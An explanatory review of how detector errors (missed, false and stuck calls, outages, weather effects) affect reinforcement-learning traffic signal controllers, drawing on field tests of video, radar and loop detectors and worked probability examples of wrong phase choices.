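# Sensor error in learned traffic signal control and how much of it a deployed controller must tolerate

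## What does a learned signal controller measure, decide and control?

Traffic signal control divides green time at a junction among movements whose paths cross. Most signals either follow a timetable or apply simple rules to detector readings. Since the 1990s researchers have also tried reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a decision rule by trial and error, nearly always in a traffic simulator. A learned controller is one whose rule comes from this training.

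In the simulator the program can read the exact position of every vehicle, but on the street it has only detectors, which miss vehicles, report vehicles that are not there, and break down. The harm can be lost efficiency, as when a signal gives green to an empty lane, or danger to people, as when it shows green to two conflicting streams or cuts a yellow short. Different parts of the equipment guard against each kind of harm, so it helps to distinguish them from the start.

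### One decision, from the road to the lamps

*Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues, 2026) simulates a simple four-way junction. In each direction, the main street has two through lanes and a left-turn lane, and the cross street has one through lane and a left-turn lane, for a total of ten approach lanes. The simulation leaves out right turns. Suppose a car stops in one of the left-turn lanes.

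Detectors report vehicles and people to a signal controller, and the term includes push buttons for pedestrians. An inductive loop is a coil of wire in the road surface. A metal body above it changes the coil's inductance, which roadside electronics register as a vehicle. Loops are fairly cheap and accurate, and they work at night and in any weather, but they suffer badly from wear, according to *The Real Deal* (Chen, Fang and Sadeh, 2022), a review of the obstacles to deploying learned controllers. With cameras, software looks for vehicles in zones drawn on the image, so an agency can move a zone without digging up the road. Cameras do worse at night and on fast roads. Radar units detect radio waves reflected from vehicles, and bad weather degrades both radar and video. Connected vehicles transmit their own position and speed, but in 2022 too few cars did so for a signal to rely on them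 alone.

A detector often sends only a call, a message that someone is present and needs green. Kwesiga and colleagues' controller also needs a count of the vehicles in every lane, which they assume will come from connected vehicles or video, and the time each current green has lasted. Its observation consists of eighteen numbers, ten lane counts and eight green timers. The controller has no other information, even if these numbers differ from the true traffic state.

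Lane counts and queue lengths are usually estimates that software derives from simpler readings. The designers of Surtrac, an adaptive system in use on real streets, had to correct for queue estimates that were too short. According to Chen and colleagues, they did so by comparing vehicle counts from detectors well upstream with counts from those at the stop line.

The trained rule, here a neural network, turns the observation into a probability for each of eight phases. A phase here is a pair of compatible movements that receive green together, such as the two opposing left turns from the main street. (American engineers number the single movements from 1 to 8 and call each one a phase.) Some phases are unavailable at any given moment because a green that has just begun must run for its minimum time. The program reduces the probability of those phases to nearly zero before it picks one.

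On the street, the learned controller's choice of phase is only a request to the signal controller, the computer in the roadside cabinet that times the yellow and the all-red clearance, enforces the minimum greens and switches the lamps. Installations differ in how they handle an inadmissible request. *Sim2Signal* (Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark in which the simulated controller drops the request and holds the current phase. The benchmark also includes the countdown that many real controllers run before a new phase takes effect. With a countdown of 20 to 60 seconds, even a perfect observation is out of date by the time the lamps change. A separate device, the conflict monitor, forces the signals into a safe state such as flashing if conflicting greens appear.

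A wrong count in one lane can therefore make the learned rule select the wrong phase, but it can't by itself make a working cabinet give conflicting traffic green at the same time. Sensor error endangers people mainly where a detector protects them directly, for instance by holding cars at red for a slow pedestrian.

### Observation, action, reward

During training, the program repeatedly receives an observation, takes an action, and gets a reward, which is a number that scores the result. Over thousands of simulated runs, it shifts towards the actions that have brought higher total rewards.

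Designers choose different observations, actions and rewards. *Reinforcement Learning in Urban Network Traffic Signal Control*, by Noaeen, Naik and colleagues, surveys 160 papers on networks of two or more junctions, published between 1994 and March 2020, and Chen and colleagues report its tallies. Queue length is by far the most common element of the observation, at 38%, followed by the current phase (11%) and the number of vehicles (10%). In 62% of the papers, the controller chooses the next phase and its duration, while in 32% it adjusts a repeating cycle. Rewards use queue lengths in 30% of cases, delay in 13% and waiting time in 9%, sometimes as the change since the last decision. Kwesiga and colleagues divide each vehicle's delay by 300 seconds and use the negative of the sum as the reward, so ten cars delayed by 30 seconds each give a reward of −1.

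Queue length thus often appears in both the observation and the reward. This is harmless in a simulator, where both are exact. But if a controller keeps learning after installation, a faulty detector corrupts both the observation and the reward it learns from.

Many learned controllers store what they have learned as an action-value function, Q(s, a). In words, this is the total future reward to expect if the controller takes action a in state s and then makes the best choice at every later step. In symbols, as Chen and colleagues give it:

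$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \Pr(s' \mid s,a)\,\Big[\, r(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \,\Big]$$

Here s′ is a possible next state, Pr(s′ | s, a) its probability, r the immediate reward, and γ a discount factor between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. At γ = 0.99, the value that Kwesiga and colleagues use, a reward one hundred decisions ahead counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. The controller computes Q for each available phase and chooses the phase with the highest value. Some designs skip this step. Kwesiga and colleagues, for example, train one network to output the choice probabilities directly. They use a second network, which estimates how good a state is, only during training.

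The formula assumes that the true state s is known. A controller on the street has only an observation, which depends on s but doesn't fully reveal it. This is called partial observability. For example, Al Rafi and colleagues include detection zones that extend only 10 metres back from the stop line, where a queue of three cars and a queue of twelve can produce the same reading. If the two queues need different phases, a rule that uses only the current reading can't choose correctly for both.

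A formal remedy for partial observability is to maintain a probability for every state the junction might be in and update those probabilities as readings arrive. This requires a good deal of computation. Chen and colleagues found that most research still assumed a fully observable junction.

### The conventional alternatives

Whether a learned controller tolerates sensor error depends on which other controllers the junction could use. Three alternatives appear in nearly every comparison.

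Fixed-time control follows a preset timetable that engineers draw up from past traffic counts, usually with different plans for different hours. It uses no detectors, so a detector fault cannot affect it. This makes it a natural minimum standard for controllers that do use detectors. If poor readings make a controller perform worse than a timetable, ignoring those readings would give better results.

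Actuated control starts, extends or ends green according to calls. A call on a red approach puts its phase in line for a green. During green, each further vehicle extends it by a few seconds, until a gap in the traffic or a preset maximum ends it. Kwesiga and colleagues call actuated control the prevailing practice and complain that many studies compare learned controllers only with fixed-time plans.

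The measured benefit of a learned controller depends heavily on the baseline. Alsaqabi (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning–Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections*, trained a controller to set green durations at a simulated junction in Kuwait and found average delay 46% below fixed-time control but 34% below actuated control. These figures imply that actuated control reduced delay by about 18% relative to fixed-time control. Kwesiga and colleagues report savings of 11 to 32%, depending on the movement, against well-tuned actuated control. Sensor error can cancel roughly this much benefit before a learned controller becomes the worse choice. This estimate is rough because bad detectors harm actuated control too, so a fair test has to feed both controllers the same faults.

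Max-pressure control gives green to the phase with the largest difference between queues upstream and downstream. The idea comes from radio networks, where Tassiulas and Ephremides proposed it in 1992 for routing packets, and two groups adapted it to traffic signals in 2012 and 2013. Al Asif, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms*, set out the usual procedure. For each movement from road l to road m, the controller computes a weight w, and then sums the weights into a pressure P for each phase φ:

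$$w(l,m) = z(l,m) - \sum_{p} r(m,p)\, z(m,p), \qquad P^{\phi} = \sum_{(l,m)\in\phi} c(l,m)\, w(l,m)$$

In the classic version, z is the number of queued vehicles. The turning ratio r(m, p) is the share of vehicles on road m that will continue to road p, and c is the rate at which a queue discharges on green. The phase with the highest pressure gets the next green.

An example shows the effect of the downstream term. Suppose all lanes discharge at the same rate, and a north–south phase serves two movements with 8 and 6 vehicles waiting and weighted downstream queues of 5 and 1. Its pressure is (8 − 5) + (6 − 1) = 8. An east–west phase has 7 and 5 vehicles waiting and weighted downstream queues of 1 and 2, so its pressure is (7 − 1) + (5 − 2) = 9. East–west goes first, although fewer vehicles are waiting there, because its downstream queues are shorter.

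Max-pressure control is mathematically guaranteed to keep queues from growing without limit under any demand that some signal plan could serve, a guarantee that learned controllers generally lack. The proof assumes that roads can hold unlimited queues, that every turning movement has its own queue and that the average turning ratios are known and constant. Max-pressure control also requires queue measurements on the roads leaving the junction, which actuated control does not need. Some learned controllers borrow from max-pressure control, including PressLight, one of the two that Al Rafi and colleagues test.

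### Kinds of sensor error

Traffic engineers think in terms of calls, while machine-learning researchers mostly think in terms of noisy numbers. A common list has to cover both.

| Error | What happens |
|---|---|
| Missed call | A road user is present and the detector reports nothing |
| False call | The detector reports a road user who is not there |
| Dropped call | The call ends while the vehicle is still waiting |
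| Stuck-on call | The call continues after the vehicle has left |
| Count bias | Counts run too high or too low on average, for example because a truck registers as several cars |
| Delay | The reading is right but arrives late |
| Random noise | Readings scatter around the true value |
| Complete outage | The detector or its data link delivers nothing at all |
| Prediction error | Vehicles in the forecast arrive at another time, turn another way or never come |

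An outage can be hard to detect because software may report it as a zero, which is also the correct reading for an empty lane. Prediction error can arise even when every detector works perfectly. It affects controllers that rely on forecasts of arriving traffic, and Al Asif and colleagues note that these forecasts become less reliable as they extend further ahead or cover a larger network. Max-pressure control does not need a demand forecast, but its turning ratios can similarly become inaccurate when an incident or a change in drivers' routes shifts the traffic.

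The errors in the table also differ in whether they are independent or persistent. An independent error is unrelated to the error in the previous reading or at the detector on the next approach. Suppose a lane count has independent random error with a standard deviation of three vehicles. If the queue doesn't change, the average of nine readings has a standard deviation of one vehicle. But if the error is persistent and the count is always three vehicles too low, the average is also three too low, however many readings it includes.

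Another safeguard, checking one detector against another, fails when the detectors share the same error. Suppose each of four cameras is useless 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, all four fail together one time in a hundred million, but if every failure comes from fog that covers the whole junction, all four fail together one time in a hundred.

Experiments with similar error percentages can differ widely in how long the errors last. Al Rafi and colleagues add fresh noise to readings in one set of trials. In another, they disable each lane's detector with a probability of 5, 20, 50 or 70% for the whole simulated episode. At a ten-lane junction, the 20% setting leaves an average of two lanes unmonitored throughout. A trial in which every lane lost a random 20% of its readings would be a much milder test, since the next reading usually fills the gap.

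### Why researchers long ignored the question

Chen and colleagues also cite the survey by Noaeen and colleagues, which found that 67% of the papers did not envisage any specific source of data. These studies fed a controller queue lengths or vehicle positions without specifying which device would supply them, so they had no device error rate to examine. Even some studies that named a data source left out sensor error, and Chen and colleagues describe several controllers that read noiseless images from a simulator. They also knew of no learned controller in use on any street in 2022, so practical failures had had little chance to make researchers address sensor error.

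This has changed in part, but it is hard to say how far the 67% share has fallen. That figure covers only papers on networks, and only up to March 2020, and none of the more recent works discussed here repeats the count. Rodrigues and Azevedo simulated sensor failures at a single junction as early as 2019, according to *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* (2025), which also lists hardware faults, data loss and detection noise as threats to a learned controller's performance.

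Newer studies are more likely to address sensing only in part than to omit it. Alsaqabi specifies aggregate counts from fixed road sensors as the data source, because that is what Kuwait's traffic authorities have. Alsaqabi also lists the omission of measurement noise as a recurring gap in the field, but tests robustness by varying traffic demand by 15% and leaves data delay and loss to future work. Kwesiga and colleagues likewise use "robustness" to mean tolerance of changing demand, and take the lane counts as given.

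The clearest sign of change is *Sim2Signal*, in which 16 of the 33 settings concern sensing: noise, failed detectors, short detection zones and combinations of them. Al Rafi and colleagues built it because, as they wrote in September 2026, the field had no standard benchmark for measuring how much a controller's performance drops between simulator and street. It covers only vehicles, so it does not test what happens when a detector misses a pedestrian.

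## How often do vehicle detectors err on the street?

Published error rates for vehicle detectors range from almost zero to more than half of all calls, depending on the device, lane, light, weather and quality of installation. Much of the detailed evidence dates from before 2015 and concerns camera systems that manufacturers have since revised. Comparable public figures for the newest cameras and combined sensors are scarce.

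Researchers usually measure errors by mounting the detector under test beside inductive loops. They log when each device switches on and off, then watch video of the disagreements to see which device was wrong.

### Three video systems at one junction

*Evaluation of Video Detection Systems Volume 2* (Medina, Benekohal and Chitturi, 2009) compared three products, Autoscope, Iteris and Peek, at a junction in Rantoul, Illinois. The cameras hung side by side about 12 metres above the road and faced one approach, which had two left-turn lanes and a shared lane for through and right-turning traffic. Each system had a detection zone in each lane at the stop line and another about 76 metres upstream, and each of these six locations also had a loop. The manufacturers or their distributors set up the systems and could adjust them twice after seeing early results, so the products were performing close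 to their best.

Software flagged every discrepancy between camera and loop detections. A video call that ended more than five seconds before the loop's call counted as dropped, and one that continued more than ten seconds after the loop's call ended counted as stuck on. The researchers then checked each flagged discrepancy on video and found no errors by the loops.

Cloudy noon is the easiest condition for a camera because there are no shadows or headlights. In ten hours of these conditions, 2,070 vehicles crossed the stop-line loops. Autoscope and Iteris missed none of them, and Peek missed one. Upstream, the systems missed between 0.6 and 1.7% of vehicles, often because a vehicle drove between two zones. No system dropped a call, and Autoscope had the only three stuck-on calls.

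False calls were more common, making up 4 to 7% of all calls at the stop line. Most came from the leftmost lane, where the rates were 9.5% for Autoscope, 15.1% for Iteris and 20.5% for Peek. In the other two lanes, no system exceeded 3%. Every false call in the leftmost lane came from a vehicle in the centre lane that either cut across the detection zone while turning or was so tall that its image covered the zone. The camera arm was too short to reach the middle of the approach, so the cameras pointed across the left-turn lanes at an angle.

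At dawn the false-call rate at the stop line rose to between 13 and 22%. Autoscope's rate in the centre lane rose from 0.9 to 23.8%, mainly because headlights in the next lane lit up its zone. Autoscope and Iteris still missed no vehicles there. Peek missed 16 of 85 vehicles in the right-hand lane, where it had missed one of 668 at noon. Nine of the 16 were turning right, and the researchers suspect that headlights pointing towards the cross street left too little contrast between the car and the dark road. They found no visible reason for the other seven. With a sample of only 85, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 27%, but even 11% is far above the rate at noon.

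Long shadows on sunny mornings caused even more false calls, up to 21% at the stop line and 43% upstream. The worst rates may have been higher, because the same summary gives its dawn figures as increases over noon. Manufacturers had by then claimed to handle shadows better, but these results give that claim little support.

### Fog, rain and snow

Medina, Benekohal and Chitturi (2009) also measured the effects of bad weather at the same site, in *Evaluation of Video Detection Systems Volume 4*. In dense fog, Autoscope and Iteris lost image contrast and switched to a mode that places constant calls. A constant call ensures that a waiting driver gets a green, but it carries no information about demand. Peek did not switch modes, and its missed calls increased sharply. A controller would therefore have received opposite errors in the same fog, depending on the product.

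In snow, more than half of all calls were false for all three systems, by day and by night. Rain had a modest effect in daylight, when about 10% of calls were false. On rainy nights, between 10 and 50% were false, mostly because wet pavement reflected headlights into neighbouring lanes.

Weather also causes errors in radar detectors, although they do not depend on visible light. Medina's group also tested two radar systems at a signalised junction. *Evaluation of Vehicle Detection Systems for Traffic Signal Operations* (Zender, Chang and Abdel-Rahim, 2016) summarises the results. In snow, false calls reached 56% and missed calls 12%. One radar produced most of its false calls when no vehicle was near the zone, and the other when a vehicle was in the next lane. Wind had little effect except in one upstream zone, where it raised false calls above 50%.

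Zender and colleagues then ran their own comparison of nine sensors in Moscow, Idaho, starting in February 2015. Four used video, two used radar, one used thermal imaging and two combined video with radar. All nine watched the same approach, which had one detection zone for through and right-turning traffic and another for the left-turn lane. In the first zone, neither radar exceeded 1.9% false calls by day or night, while nearly all the other sensors got worse after dark. The left-turn lane was harder to monitor because drivers turning left out of the side street cut across it when it was empty. False calls there ranged from 0.5% for a radar to 19.2% for the thermal sensor, both at night.

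The thermal result is surprising because a thermal sensor detects heat and should work equally well in the dark. An earlier test cited by Zender and colleagues found that two thermal systems performed almost the same by day and by night. The geometry of the Idaho junction may explain part of the discrepancy, since a car that crosses the wrong zone can trigger a thermal sensor as well as a camera.

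| Sensors and state | Condition | False calls | Missed calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three video systems, Illinois | Cloudy noon | Below 4% in four of six zones, up to 21% in the others | Below 1% at the stop line, up to 2.8% upstream |
| Three video systems, Illinois | Rain by day | Around 10% | No large change |
| Three video systems, Illinois | Snow | Over 50% | No large change |
| Two radars, Illinois | Good weather | Up to 4% | Up to 6% |
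| Two radars, Illinois | Rain | Up to 17% | Up to 5% |
| Two radars, Illinois | Snow | Up to 56% | Up to 12% |
| Nine sensors, Idaho | Day and night | 0.5 to 19.2% in the left-turn lane | 0.3 to 3.4% |
| Nine sensors, Idaho | Wind, rain or snow | Higher than in good weather in nearly every comparison | Up to 2.8% |

In these tests, bad weather usually added more false calls than missed calls, so a controller would mostly waste green time. The exceptions were dense fog and, for one system, dawn, when the cameras missed real vehicles.

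### The same products at other sites

The Illinois results look mild compared with those from an earlier test of the same three brands in Indiana. Indiana had suspended the use of video detection after a critical report in 2001. The manufacturers then advised on where to put the cameras, and researchers built new test sites that included a camera in the recommended position. Rhodes, Smaglik and Bullock (2006), in *Vendor Comparison of Video Detection Systems*, compared the products with loop detectors at one of these sites, in Noblesville, in May and September 2005. They counted only errors that lasted more than five seconds.

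Rhodes and colleagues found between 9 and 147 missed calls and between 16 and 149 false calls, depending on the system and the day. The abstract gives the test length as 24 hours, which would make 147 missed calls about one every ten minutes. The recommendations give it as 48 hours, which would halve that rate. The loops produced one missed call, when a driver took an erratic path, and one false call. Rhodes and colleagues concluded that none of the three systems was acceptable and that Indiana should keep its moratorium.

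Systems that missed almost nothing at the stop line in Rantoul missed a lot in Noblesville. This may be partly because the Rantoul systems ran slightly newer software and the noon test didn't cover nighttime. Maintenance probably matters too. In Indiana, accuracy seemed to decline over time, and the systems appeared to need recalibration only four months after the vendors' own staff set them up. Camera position also matters. *Evaluation of Stop Bar Video Detection Accuracy at Signalized Intersections* (Rhodes, Bullock and colleagues, 2006), a companion study at West Lafayette, found that a camera directly above the stop line performed very consistently by day and by night.

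A side-by-side test holds the site constant, so it can't show how much results vary between sites. *Traffic Signal Vehicle Detection, One Size Does Not Fit All* (Uddin and Sultana, 2019) reports errors recorded over 20 signal cycles at each of 30 working junctions in Mississippi. The nine sensor models produced 94 errors, very unevenly distributed. One radar model had 27 errors at three sites, and the published mean and standard deviation imply that 25 of them occurred at a single site. Another radar model had none at five sites.

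This does not prove that the second radar is better, because with so few sites per model, Uddin and Sultana found no statistically significant difference between models. At five of the 30 junctions, the detectors performed so much worse than identical units elsewhere that the state's engineers suspected a malfunction, re-aimed them and had the tests repeated. Two of these junctions used the radar model with no recorded errors, so its perfect score may partly reflect the adjustment. The five suspect junctions also suggest that about one installation in six was working badly until somebody checked it.

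### What a single accuracy figure hides

Vendors and buyers often want a single accuracy figure, and the easiest to obtain is a comparison of total counts. Peek's results at dawn in Rantoul show that this comparison can be badly misleading. The numbers of false and missed calls below are calculated from the percentages that Medina and colleagues published.

| Lane at the stop line | Loop calls | Peek calls | False calls | Missed calls |
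|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 72 | 101 | 29 | 0 |
| Centre | 100 | 107 | 5 | 0 |
| Right | 85 | 59 | 0 | 16 |
| All three | 257 | 267 | 34 | 16 |

Peek placed 34 false calls and missed 16 vehicles. These errors largely cancelled in the total, which was within 4% of the loops' total and could be presented as 96% accuracy, but they did not cancel within any lane. A controller that counted each call as one vehicle would have read 40% too many vehicles in the left lane and 31% too few in the right. If those lanes need different phases, such errors can favour the wrong one.

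Calls are also a poor substitute for counts even when the detector makes no mistakes. At noon Autoscope placed 1,584 calls for 2,070 vehicles without missing any, so many calls must have covered several closely spaced vehicles. This hardly matters for actuated control, because one call is enough to request a green, but a learned controller that needs the number of vehicles in each lane would get a count about a quarter too low. Smaglik, Sobie and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Adaptive/Responsive Signal Control Performance*, compared cameras and radars with loops at four sites in Oregon in fair weather. They advise caution in using cameras and radars to supply data for adaptive control, because these sensors work in an inherently different way from loops.

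Errors can also grow with traffic. Zender and colleagues describe a Minnesota test in which a freeway radar miscounted by 1.6% in light traffic and by up to 20% in heavy congestion. Freeway traffic differs from a queue at a signal, but a similar pattern there would make counts least accurate when the controller's choices affect the most people.

An average over a year hides such periods. Suppose 3% of a camera's calls are false in ordinary weather and 50% in snow, and 4% of its calls fall in snowy hours. Its annual rate is just under 5%, which sounds tolerable but describes neither condition. An average over all road users can likewise hide errors for one group. If motorcycles are 1% of traffic and a detector misses half of them, they add only half a percentage point to its missed-call rate. In Rantoul, three of the vehicles that crossed an upstream zone undetected at noon in cloudy weather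 were motorcycles. Iteris missed two and Peek missed one.

Many errors measured on the street are persistent rather than independent. Trucks can trigger a left-turn zone all day, and a camera can place constant calls for as long as fog lasts.

### Outages and how long they last

Loops served as the reference in most of these tests and did very well, but older loops in ordinary service can be much worse. Smaglik and colleagues found performance problems in more than half of the loops at their four Oregon sites, and they recommend continuous monitoring of detector health whatever technology an agency buys. Four sites are too few to give a failure rate for a whole state, but they do show that an agency cannot expect a typical old installation to send a controller data as good as that from the near-perfect loops in Illinois and Indiana.

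The largest fleet with a published health figure is on California's freeways, with 25,000 loops at 8,000 stations. On a typical day in 2005, only 60% of the network delivered reliable measurements, according to Rajagopal and Varaiya's *Evaluating the Health of California's Loop Sensor Network*. *Health of California's Loop Detector System* (Rajagopal and Varaiya, 2007) attributes the outages mainly to the communication network that carried the data. It also reports that a repair programme brought no improvement at two-thirds of the loops its crews visited and only marginal improvement at the rest.

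The 60% figure is two decades old and concerns freeways, whose loops send data to a distant control centre. A loop at a signal usually has a short cable to the roadside cabinet, so transmission is less likely to fail. That risk increases if a learned controller runs on a central server or uses readings from neighbouring junctions.

Loops also fail in the road. The *Traffic Detector Handbook* from the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) notes that modern loop electronics seldom break down and that how long a loop lasts depends largely on how well it was installed. In an old survey of eight western states, included in an appendix to the handbook, seven named poor sealing of the slot cut for the wire as a main cause of failure. The eighth, Alaska, used only preformed loops and reported no failures.

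The share of time that a detector is out of service depends on repair time as much as on the failure rate. If it works for an average time F before it fails, and an average time R passes before somebody notices the fault and repairs it, then in the long run

$$\text{share of time out of service} = \frac{R}{F+R}$$

A detector that fails after five years on average is out of service 0.4% of the time if repair takes a week and 9% of the time if it takes six months. At a junction with ten such detectors that fail independently, at least one is out about 4% of the time with one-week repairs and 61% with six-month repairs. Applied to California's network, the formula implies that a typical loop lost about two days of data for every three days of reliable data.

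Measured repair times are harder to find than failure rates, and agencies may not know when a fault began. According to an FHWA account of Florida's practice in the 2000s, an operator checked the loops, cameras and signs each day and entered the failures in a spreadsheet. For loops, the operator checked only whether data was arriving, so a dead loop would show up within a day, but a loop that sent plausible wrong values could go unnoticed for months.

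Detection can also fail at several junctions at once. *Performance Evaluation of Different Detection Technologies for Signalized Intersections in Minnesota* (Grossman, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) reports that detection failures in the cold winter of 2021 forced Minnesota's transportation department to put several junctions on recall. On recall, the controller serves a phase in every cycle as if a vehicle were waiting, so the signal works much like a fixed-time one. Grossman and colleagues point out that such failures are a safety hazard until somebody discovers them.

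These figures help in judging whether simulated failure rates are realistic. The mildest setting in the *Sim2Signal* benchmark, 5%, is about right for a junction whose owner takes a few months to repair a fault. The benchmark's 50% setting is plausible for a neglected network, given California's 40%, but too high for a well-kept one.

### Newer sensors, pedestrians and cyclists

Grossman and colleagues note that earlier evaluations struggled to stay current because products change faster than researchers can test them. Their own study followed two recent camera products, Iteris Vantage Next and Autoscope Vision, at six junctions in the Minneapolis–Saint Paul area through all seasons. Neither was better in every condition. Autoscope Vision was less prone to a blocked lens in winter storms, a fault that usually requires a crew on site. Glare had a minor effect, making calls start early or late.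 Some junctions had more failures than others with the same equipment, which fits older evidence that the site matters as much as the product.

*Using Alternative Technologies to Detect Vehicles at Signalized Intersections* (Minnesota Transportation Research, 2024) reports that detectors embedded in the road, such as loops, don't always register electric cars, bicycles or motorcycles. An agency that tests its detectors mainly with ordinary cars may never notice these misses. In July 2024, Caltrans, the California transportation department, described a method that compares detectors with video, and researchers have used a prototype to check whether a new detector recognises bicycles and tells them apart from cars and trucks.

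The most ambitious recent independent test covers software that combines several kinds of sensor to find pedestrians as well as vehicles. *Creating a Data Science Competition for Intersection Safety Systems* (Goli, Townsend and colleagues, 2026) describes how the US transportation department recorded a closed test junction in Virginia with eight ordinary cameras, five thermal cameras, four radars and two lidars, which measure distance with laser light. Dummies replaced people in dangerous scenes, including a conflict between a car and an adult pedestrian (U.S. DOT webinar, 2026). Competing teams received the same recordings, and their software had to locate each road user, predict its path and warn of conflicts. The department received thirteen entries in October 2024.

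All the teams were scored against the same labelled data, which makes the comparison much fairer than one between vendors' own figures. But its scores don't translate into missed calls per hour. For conflict warnings the judges used the F2 score. If P is the share of warnings that were correct and R is the share of real conflicts that the software predicted, then

$$F_2 = \frac{5PR}{4P+R}$$

The formula penalises a missed conflict more than a false alarm. Software that catches 90% of conflicts but is right in only 50% of its warnings scores 0.78, while software that catches 50% and is right in 90% of its warnings scores 0.55. This is a sensible way to rank entries for safety, but an engineer who wants a signal to hold cars at red for a slow pedestrian would still need to know how often the detector misses pedestrians at night, in rain or behind a truck. The test also used recordings from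 a single junction, which Goli and colleagues acknowledge limited what it could show about complete systems in live operation.

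## How does a detection or prediction error become a bad signal decision?

A detector error usually affects the signals by distorting the queue estimates the controller uses to choose a phase. That choice determines which vehicles are still waiting at the next decision and when the others reach the next junction. The error can grow or disappear at any of these steps.

### From readings to a queue estimate

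The simplest way to estimate a queue is to subtract the number of vehicles counted at the stop line from the number counted at an advance detector upstream. Amini, Pedarsani and colleagues simulate a queue in *Queue-Length Estimation Using Real-Time Traffic Data* where the advance detector counts 95% of vehicles and the stop-line detector counts 85%. At about 1,000 vehicles an hour, this difference adds a nonexistent vehicle to the estimate every 36 seconds on average.

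This drift comes from the difference between the two detectors' error rates. If both missed 10% of vehicles, the estimate would be about 10% too low on average, but it wouldn't drift.

Software can cancel the accumulated error by resetting the estimate to zero whenever the queue is known to be empty, but the queue seldom empties in heavy traffic. The simulated queue receives an average of 16.8 vehicles per 60-second cycle and can discharge 18, so errors may build up over several cycles. The reset also depends on the stop-line detector. A stuck-on call at that detector would prevent the reset, and a badly timed missed call could erase a real queue from the estimate.

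The same detector fault can make a queue estimate too long or too short, depending on where the detector is. A report for Caltrans covers two loop detector errors that are difficult to diagnose in the field: splashover, in which a vehicle also triggers the loop in the next lane, and pulse breakup, in which one vehicle produces two or more pulses. Pulse breakup at the advance detector adds extra arrivals, so the estimate is too long. At the stop line it adds departures that never happened, so the estimate is too short.

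Connected vehicles report their own positions, so estimates based on them don't drift in this way, but the unconnected vehicles between them go unobserved. *A Simple Traffic Signal Control Using Queue Length Information* (Comert, Cetin and Begashaw, 2020) simulated traffic in which half the vehicles were connected. Its best estimator had a typical error of 0.7 vehicles when the average queue was 5.7 vehicles, and 3.4 vehicles when it was 18.

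### When an error changes the decision

Suppose 12 vehicles are waiting on approach A and 9 on approach B, and the controller gives green to the approach with the longer measured queue. An error has an immediate effect only if it changes which approach gets the green. If A's queue is counted as 10, A still gets the green, but if it is counted as 8, B gets it instead.

First, let the detectors on both approaches miss each vehicle independently with a probability of 15%. The count on A, called X, then follows a binomial distribution with 12 trials and a success probability of 0.85. The count on B, called Y, follows one with 9 trials and the same probability. B wins outright if Y exceeds X:

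$$\Pr(Y>X)=\sum_{x=0}^{8}\binom{12}{x}\,0.85^{x}\,0.15^{12-x}\,\Pr(Y>x)\approx 0.03$$

The counts tie in another 7% of cases, so a controller that breaks ties at random would choose wrongly in only about 7% of all cases.

Now suppose that glare hides each vehicle on A with a probability of 40%, while the count on B is exact. B wins outright whenever the camera counts eight or fewer of A's twelve vehicles:

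$$\Pr(X\le 8)=1-\sum_{x=9}^{12}\binom{12}{x}\,0.6^{x}\,0.4^{12-x}=1-(0.142+0.064+0.017+0.002)\approx 0.77$$

The wrong phase now wins 77% of the time, mainly because the error affects only one queue. If glare hid 40% of both queues, both counts would shrink in proportion and B would win outright only about 15% of the time.

The 77% figure also assumes that the camera misses a new random set of vehicles at each decision. But glare may cover the same part of the image for an hour. If it always hides the last five vehicles in A's queue, the count is 7 every time and the controller always chooses B.

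The gap between the best and second-best phase determines how much error a decision can absorb. With 12 vehicles against 11 and 15% misses on both sides, the shorter queue wins outright 21% of the time, compared with 3% for 12 against 9. But the wrong choice then costs little, because the queues are nearly equal. The same holds for a controller that uses an action-value function. If a* is the best phase and a′ the one it picks by mistake, a single flip costs

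$$Q(s,a^{*})-Q(s,a')$$

provided that the values are accurate and every later decision is correct. Small independent errors mostly flip close decisions, whereas a large error on one approach can also flip decisions that matter a lot.

The gap is harder to express as a number of vehicles when the controller is a neural network. Under the longest-queue rule, missing one more vehicle on A can only make the rule less likely to choose A, but ordinary training doesn't guarantee that a network will behave this way. Chen and colleagues describe work on substitute rules that respond in a consistent direction as each input rises, which would make the effect of a miscount easier to predict.

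Some controllers set the length of a green instead of choosing the next phase, and then even a small error can have some effect. Comert and colleagues set the maximum green for a street with a queue of N₁, when N₂ vehicles wait on the cross street, in proportion to

$$\frac{N_1^2}{N_1+N_2}$$

within preset limits. With queues of 12 and 9, counting the 12 as 7 cuts the maximum green by 55%, whereas undercounting both queues by 15% cuts it by just 15%. Here too, an error on one side does more harm than an error that both sides share.

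All these rules treat the estimate as exact. *Uncertainty-Aware Counterfactual Traffic Signal Control with Predictive Safety and Starvation-Avoidance Constraints* (Bodagala and Bodagala, 2026) proposes a controller whose model of the junction includes the uncertainty of camera readings. In principle, such a controller can give less weight to a count of 7 from a camera facing the sun.

### Vehicles that nobody detects

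In the longest-queue example, missing a few vehicles usually does little harm because the detector still registers most of a queue of twelve. But if the detector misses the only car on a side street, the approach appears empty and nothing prompts the controller to serve it.

Suppose the detector misses the car with probability m in each signal cycle, independently of the previous cycle. The chance of exactly k missed cycles before detection is mᵏ(1 − m), so the expected extra wait, in cycles, is

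$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} k\,m^{k}(1-m)=\frac{m}{1-m}$$

If a cycle lasts 90 seconds, this is about 16 seconds (0.18 cycles) at m = 0.15 and one minute at m = 0.4.

A motorcycle that never triggers the loop is a persistent miss. It waits until a detectable vehicle pulls up behind it or a timer gives the approach a green. If detectable vehicles arrive at random at ten an hour, the average wait without a timer is six minutes. At two an hour, it is half an hour. Most riders would probably go through the red long before that, so the error creates a safety risk as well as a delay. Chen and colleagues mention a learned controller that limits the duration of reds because long ones frustrate drivers into unsafe behaviour.

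Max-pressure control can strand a vehicle even with perfect detectors, because a single waiting vehicle may never produce the highest pressure if no others join it. Li, Okoth and Jabari (2020) discuss this "last packet problem", a term from communication networks, in *Backpressure Control with Estimated Queue Lengths for Urban Network Traffic*. One remedy replaces queue length with the waiting time of the first vehicle in line. But the controller can't time a vehicle that its detectors miss, and in simulated attacks that Li and colleagues cite, this version was more vulnerable to false arrival times.

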